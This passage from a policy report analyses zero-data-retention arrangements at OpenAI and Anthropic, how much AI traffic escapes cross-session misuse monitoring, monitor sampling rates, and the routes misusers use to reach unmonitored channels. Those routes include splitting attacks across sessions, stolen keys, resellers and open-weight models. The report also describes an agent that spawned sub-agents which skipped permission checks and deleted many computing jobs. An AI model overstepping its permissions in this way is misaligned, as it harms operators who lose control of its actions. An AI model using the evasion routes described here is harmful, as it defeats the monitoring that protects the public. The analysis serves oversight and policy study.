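Gogia thinks this kind of system is entirely feasible but hard to verify. The insurer's key service may log that the scanner unlocked 4,000 records on Tuesday. That looks normal if the insurer had 4,000 new records. If the scanner unlocked the same record 50 times, someone should ask why. But the log can't show what the scanner was looking for or what it did with the text after decrypting it.

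A scanner that looks for malware could also look for trade secrets, union organisers or news about a rival's products. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that their staff can't see the text, and Anthropic promises not to use it to train models or classifiers. A customer has to take these promises largely on trust, as it does under ordinary ZDR, but now the provider's systems have regular access to a month of prompts at once.

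Some customers influenced the design. Anthropic published a statement that eight members of a financial-industry group had helped define what automated review could examine at a systemically important bank and when, if ever, a person could look. Their involvement is better than no outside scrutiny, but a bank that helped design a system has a stake in it, and other customers can't inspect what the group agreed to.

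Anthropic also offers audit logs for organisations that leave their records with it, which let eligible customers see when someone has accessed their data. These logs would reveal an employee who looked at records out of curiosity, but they would not reveal that a classifier was flagging too much.

Running the scanner in sealed hardware, as Tetali suggests for safety checks, would let customers verify which program received the key. However, OpenAI did not mention sealed hardware when it announced Private Safety Processing, nor did Anthropic when it announced its system.

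### How often are the alerts right?

Neither company gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system, and Pogorelec's report on Anthropic's beta contains neither. Without these rates, it is impossible to compare the two systems or to know how much of the detection lost under ordinary ZDR either one recovers. The best available evidence comes from laboratory monitors such as Magnet, which worked on different data under different conditions.

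False alarms matter more when the customer has to investigate them. At Magnet's inferred false-positive rate of about 3.6%, a bank with 20,000 users would have about 700 innocent people to investigate, and its security team would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would have 20, which a small team could handle. The providers presumably aim for something much closer to the lower rate, but a strict threshold would miss more of the patient attackers.

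Customers could measure some of this themselves. A bank's security testers could spend a few weeks staging attacks on its own account, with each attack split over several sessions, and count how many produced an alert. They should warn the provider first, so that it doesn't suspend the bank. If 15 of 20 staged attacks produced an alert, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. Several banks would have to pool their results to get a useful figure.

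The bank could also count how many real alerts turned out to be innocent. It would learn about misuse the scanner missed only if a victim or a journalist reported it. Only the providers can run the same test across many customers, and they would have to publish the results for anyone else to judge whether a 30-day record is worth keeping.

### Does this deserve the name "zero retention"?

OpenAI describes Private Safety Processing as preserving ZDR. Anthropic calls its version EFS ZDR and explains in its documentation that "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Both descriptions are accurate under the usual definition of ZDR, which covers only what the provider keeps. A customer with ordinary ZDR could always keep its own copy of every prompt, and this did not break the provider's promise.

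Critics object that the customer used to have a choice. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, calls Anthropic's arrangement "closer to zero data custody", because Anthropic keeps standing permission to read the data. Convective's complaint is milder. It praises OpenAI for publishing the exceptions, but points out that the retention has moved into storage the customer owns, which most compliance teams don't picture when they read "zero retention".

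Help Net Security quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo describing the same arrangement approvingly: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." He and MindStudio agree on the facts, and both use the word "custody", but they disagree about whether custody is the part of ZDR that matters.

A bank that has promised its clients that no outside company will store their data can keep that promise by storing the records itself. An intruder at the AI company would then find no archive of the bank's prompts. A therapist's app that has promised its users that no record of their conversations will exist can't honestly use either system, because the app maker would store a record for a month. An intruder could steal that record from the app maker, or a court could order the app maker to hand it over.

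Courts may also examine how separate the provider is from the records. Under American rules, a party to a lawsuit may have to produce documents in its possession, custody or control. OpenAI could argue that it has no control over records in the insurer's storage, especially if the insurer can withdraw the key. An opposing lawyer could answer that OpenAI has an index of the records, requires the insurer to keep them for 30 days, and has software that reads them.

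"Customer-held retention" would be a clearer name, and OpenAI already uses the word "retention" for the version in which it stores the data itself. A customer that has to make promises to its own clients should tell them both that the AI company keeps no copy and that the company's software can read 30 days of prompts in the customer's storage.

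## How much AI use escapes cross-session monitoring

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of its traffic, revenue or customers under ZDR. On plausible assumptions, between 14% and 60% of the text that AI models process escapes cross-session monitoring, and ZDR on the developers' own APIs accounts for only about a sixth of that.

Anthropic probably knows its own figure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap records that the company finished an internal report on 29 March 2026 about how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, and it could hardly have written that report without counting its ZDR customers. Neither the roadmap nor the September announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the count. The announcement mentions talks with a quarter of the Fortune 100, but those companies were helping to design a privacy system, so their number doesn't show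 how common ZDR is among customers in general.

### What usage studies leave out

AI companies publish studies of how people use their models. Sorting conversations by topic requires their text, so customers whose text a company deletes will be missing from its studies unless it labels each request while answering and keeps only the label.

One edition of Anthropic's Economic Index excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to the research site Empirical Economics of AI. In September 2025 Anthropic added "a large fraction" of its first-party API traffic, which customers send to Anthropic directly. That fraction could be 60% or 95%, and the missing traffic could be from ZDR customers or something else. The February 2026 sample covered the Claude.ai website and the first-party API, which PPC Land distinguishes from Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

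OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) used aggregated data from a customer base of more than a million businesses. OpenAI classified messages by content automatically, and its staff did not read individual customers' data. It took the same approach in a 2026 study, according to *OpenAI Introduces B2B Signals to Measure Enterprise AI Adoption*. Some of OpenAI's figures, such as a 320-fold rise in reasoning tokens per organisation in one year, need only usage counts, which OpenAI keeps even under ZDR. A bank with ZDR could therefore be included in a figure about volume but missing from a figure about tasks.

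The amount of use that could go unrecorded is probably growing. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) for March found that coding work was still moving from Claude.ai to the API, where customers may be able to get ZDR. By June, Anthropic found that sessions increasingly consisted of long agent jobs, which process far more text than chats.

### People, organisations, money and text

Measured by number of users, very little AI use escapes cross-session monitoring. Late in 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and 7 million paid workplace accounts, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT. Providers often keep consumer chats for much longer than 30 days. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, gives a default of 18 months for Google's Gemini and five years at Anthropic for users who don't opt out of training. However, the ChatGPT user counts leave out everyone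 who uses a model through another company's app.

The share of customers with ZDR can be much smaller than the share of text it covers. Suppose 2,000 of a provider's one million business customers, or 0.2%, have ZDR. If each sends 100 times as much text as a customer without it, they send about 17% of the text.

Revenue is another way to estimate how much AI use escapes cross-session monitoring. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI boasts enterprise win days after internal ‘code red’ on Google threat*, reported that most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions. For spending by businesses, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* cites Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Menlo attributed 40% of this spending to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google, which leaves 12% for everyone else, including developers of open-weight models such as Meta.

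PYMNTS describes the three companies' combined 88% as a share of usage, but it is the sum of their shares of spending. The difference matters because open-weight models are usually cheaper. If the other companies' models cost a fifth as much for the same amount of text, their 12% of spending would buy about 41% of the text.

### A low case and a high case

The amount of text, measured in tokens, is the most useful of these measures for estimating how much use goes unmonitored. The market has changed a lot since late 2025, so the figures from then are only a rough guide, and every percentage in the table is an assumption about autumn 2026.

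Text counts as monitored in the table if a company other than the customer either stores it and can compare it with other requests, or can scan a copy that the customer stores. Each cell is a channel's share of all text multiplied by the fraction of the channel's text that is unmonitored.

| Channel | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans | 50% × 0% = 0% | 20% × 0% = 0% |
| Developers' APIs and business plans, ordinary terms | 25% × 0% = 0% | 15% × 0% = 0% |
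| Developers' APIs, ZDR | 2% × 100% = 2% | 10% × 100% = 10% |
| Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | 12% × 25% = 3% | 20% × 75% = 15% |
| Proprietary models on customers' premises | 1% × 100% = 1% | 5% × 100% = 5% |
| Open weights | 10% × 80% = 8% | 30% × 100% = 30% |
| **Total** | **14%** | **60%** |

The consumer share is much lower in the high case because a few programmers can use more tokens than a large number of chat users. If one person's chats use 5,000 tokens a day and a long coding job uses 10 million, that job uses as many tokens as 2,000 people chatting for a day.

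Based on the ZDR figures, ZDR customers send about 7% of the business text on developers' own services in the low case and 40% in the high case. A few banks and software companies could account for a share as high as 40%.

The cloud range is wide because logging terms vary so much, even between models on Google's cloud. The low case for open weights assumes that hosting companies monitor a fifth of the traffic, and the high case assumes they monitor none.

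The assumptions in the low case all lower the estimate and those in the high case all raise it, so the true figure probably lies well inside the range. In each case, open-weight models account for at least half of the total. If OpenAI and Anthropic abolished ZDR on their own APIs and every customer stayed, the total would fall only to 12% in the low case and 50% in the high case. For proprietary models alone, the unmonitored share is about 7% in the low case and 43% in the high case.

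The estimate is generous to providers in one respect, because it assumes they examine everything they store. Anthropic doesn't examine everything even from its own internal use of AI. According to rud.is, the more thorough of Anthropic's two monitors covers 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of nearly everything else. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a monitor would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of a patient attacker's 20 requests.

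Anthropic may sample different customers' traffic at quite different rates, and it can go back to stored text after a tip. But it is still building some of the tools it needs to make full use of its records. By January 2027, it wants a system that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human help. The first version will cover possible cyberattacks on only some of its products.

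### How the rule changes of 2026 affected the total

Anthropic's 30-day rule applied only to its most capable models, so it affected the total amount of AI use that escapes cross-session monitoring much less than one might expect from the argument about it. Suppose Anthropic's ZDR customers have 100 requests and would like to send 40 of them to the best generally available model.

Before June 2026, the customers could send all 100 requests with no record. Suppose that under the 30-day rule they accept retention for 10 and send the other 30 to older models. In September, the interim arrangement lets them send 20 requests to the best model without a record, including five that had been under retention. In November, Anthropic opens customer-held storage as a public beta, and the customers switch half of those 20 to it.

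| Period | Older models, no record | Best model, no record | Best model, with a record | Share of all 100 with no record | Share of best-model use with no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30-day rule, from 9 June | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Interim ZDR, from 1 September | 75 | 20 | 5 | 95% | 80% |
| Customer-held monitoring, from November | 75 | 10 | 15 | 85% | 40% |

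The unmonitored share of requests to the best model falls from 100% to zero and then rises partway back, but the share across all requests never falls below 85%. Even if Anthropic handled half of the ZDR traffic in the high case, the drop from 100% to 85% would lower the 60% total by less than one percentage point.

Plain zero data retention was still available in November, so the effect of Private Safety Processing on OpenAI's traffic depends on how many customers chose it or had to accept it.

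The rule concentrated monitoring where a successful attacker could do the most harm. But customers who stayed on older models to keep ZDR were using the same kind of models that attackers were misusing. The cyber cases Anthropic reported in September involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

### Why traffic is a poor measure of risk

Most unmonitored traffic comes from people doing their jobs. The danger depends on how many misusers can get into an unmonitored channel, and a small channel can be open to more of them than a large one.

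Suppose 1,000 people are trying to misuse a provider's models, cross-session monitoring catches half of those it covers, and anyone who can reach an unmonitored channel uses it. If monitoring covered everyone, it would catch 500 people.

In the first case, 30% of traffic is unmonitored, but only 2% of misusers can use the unmonitored channel. Of 1,000 misusers, 20 escape monitoring, and the provider catches 490 of the other 980. It would have caught 10 more if all traffic had been monitored.

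If the figures are reversed, so that 2% of traffic is unmonitored and 30% of misusers can reach it, 300 misusers escape monitoring. The provider catches 350 of the remaining 700, which is 150 fewer than it would catch if all traffic were monitored. That is fifteen times as many lost detections as in the first example, even though the unmonitored channel carries only a fifteenth as much traffic.

Closing the two channels would also reduce privacy by different amounts. If the provider handles a billion requests a month, closing the first channel would require it to store another 300 million requests a month to catch 10 more people, or 30 million for each person. Closing the second would require it to store another 20 million to catch 150 more people, or about 133,000 for each. A regulator who looked only at traffic would probably target the first channel by mistake.

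The number of misusers is also a crude measure. If the 20 people in the first case include a state-sponsored group planning to attack hospitals, they could matter more than 300 petty fraudsters.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but leaving a monitored service for one helps a misuser only if the model is good enough for the job. According to rud.is, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, approval checks for ZDR do little to stop a determined attacker, who can download an equally capable model. If open models are still some months behind, as they generally have been, a ZDR account with a leading model gives an attacker more capability than an open model would, so it matters who can get one.

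### Getting approved

OpenAI and Anthropic both approve ZDR customers individually. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that ZDR for Claude Code on Claude Enterprise is open only to qualified accounts. Customers request customer-held storage through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing it does not guarantee access.

Neither company spells out its criteria in its data retention documentation. Anthropic has been more open about a different privilege, which lets some users work without certain classifiers. It manually reviews whether these users' organisations are legitimate, whether they follow Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information.

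A similar check for ZDR would stop someone with a throwaway email address and a stolen credit card. It would probably also stop most other criminals, because they won't wait weeks for a contract. It would be less effective against a real company with a hidden purpose. The disguised virus-research platform, for example, served real scientists and could have looked like a respectable customer.

Customers at both companies apply for ZDR through the sales team, and salespeople have a reason to say yes when the contract is large. Some applicants want ZDR only to get local data storage, which is unrelated to how well they control their users.

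### Employees and contractors

When a provider approves an organisation, it also gives access to the people who work there. Suppose a provider has approved 1,000 organisations with an average of 5,000 employees who can use the model. That is 5 million people, none of whom the provider has vetted. If one in 100,000 would seriously misuse the model, that is 50 people.

Insider misuse is probably a smaller problem at banks, which watch their staff closely, than at companies that give staff a shared API key and keep no logs.

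The closest documented cases come from Anthropic's own suppliers and staff. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, according to rud.is. The key worked for about two weeks and gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no access to customer data.

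The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biology classifiers. A provider that relies on a ZDR customer to vet that customer's users delegates vetting in much the same way.

Insiders can also cause harm by accident when their AI use is unmonitored. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

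### Stolen keys

Someone who uses stolen credentials bypasses the approval process. In September 2026, Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen over the previous few months involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. The French-speaking hacker who attacked European political organisations used only stolen keys.

Nobody has published how many stolen keys belong to ZDR customers. If 5% do and a thief steals ten keys at random, the chance of getting at least one with ZDR is:

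1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Someone who steals a key can therefore end up with ZDR without seeking it. Large companies might protect their keys better than small ones, which would lower the figure. But they also have more developers and more software in which to leave a key by mistake.

Key theft is also the kind of misuse a provider can best detect without access to the text, from a spike in activity or an unfamiliar network address. The customer can set a spending limit, accept requests only from its own servers, and use keys that expire after an hour, which are of little use for a month-long campaign. These measures intrude on privacy much less than a 30-day record does, though a careful thief who imitates the owner's normal volume from inside the owner's network could still evade them.

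### Apps and resellers

A company with ZDR can build a product on a developer's model and sell it to thousands of people. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) examines two large examples, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot, and finds that they use different technical designs to support zero retention. A business that buys such a product may benefit from zero-retention terms without negotiating with the model's developer.

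Anthropic's interim arrangement allows something similar even for its most capable general models, and in November the company was working to include more products. A product's business customers still have to qualify, and a software company that earns money from each of them may decide which ones do.

Some routes to zero data retention (ZDR) involve much less checking, such as OpenRouter's ZDR setting for individual requests. A misuser can find a gateway or app like this far more easily than they can pass a check at OpenAI or Anthropic. The operators of the disguised virus-research platform had already found a ZDR service to use.

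One popular app can therefore turn the first case in the example into the second. While only vetted banks have ZDR, perhaps 2% of misusers can reach an unmonitored channel. If a writing assistant with ZDR then opens to anyone with an email address, that share might jump to 30%, even though total ZDR traffic barely changes.

A provider could still grant ZDR to apps, but more readily to those that verify their users, send a stable code for each user, and either keep their own records for 30 days or let the provider scan them. It could require ordinary logging for apps that anyone can join anonymously. The maker of the therapist's app that promises to keep no record would find this hard to accept, so the provider might instead limit the app to weaker models.

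Providers could also estimate what share of misusers get ZDR accounts. Counting bans would miss too many of them, so providers could count tips from outsiders, which don't depend on the provider's logs. If outsiders reported 200 operations and the provider traced ten to ZDR accounts, the ZDR share would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. If ZDR customers sent 20% of the provider's traffic, a 5% share of the reported operations would be good evidence that the provider's approval checks were keeping most misusers out.
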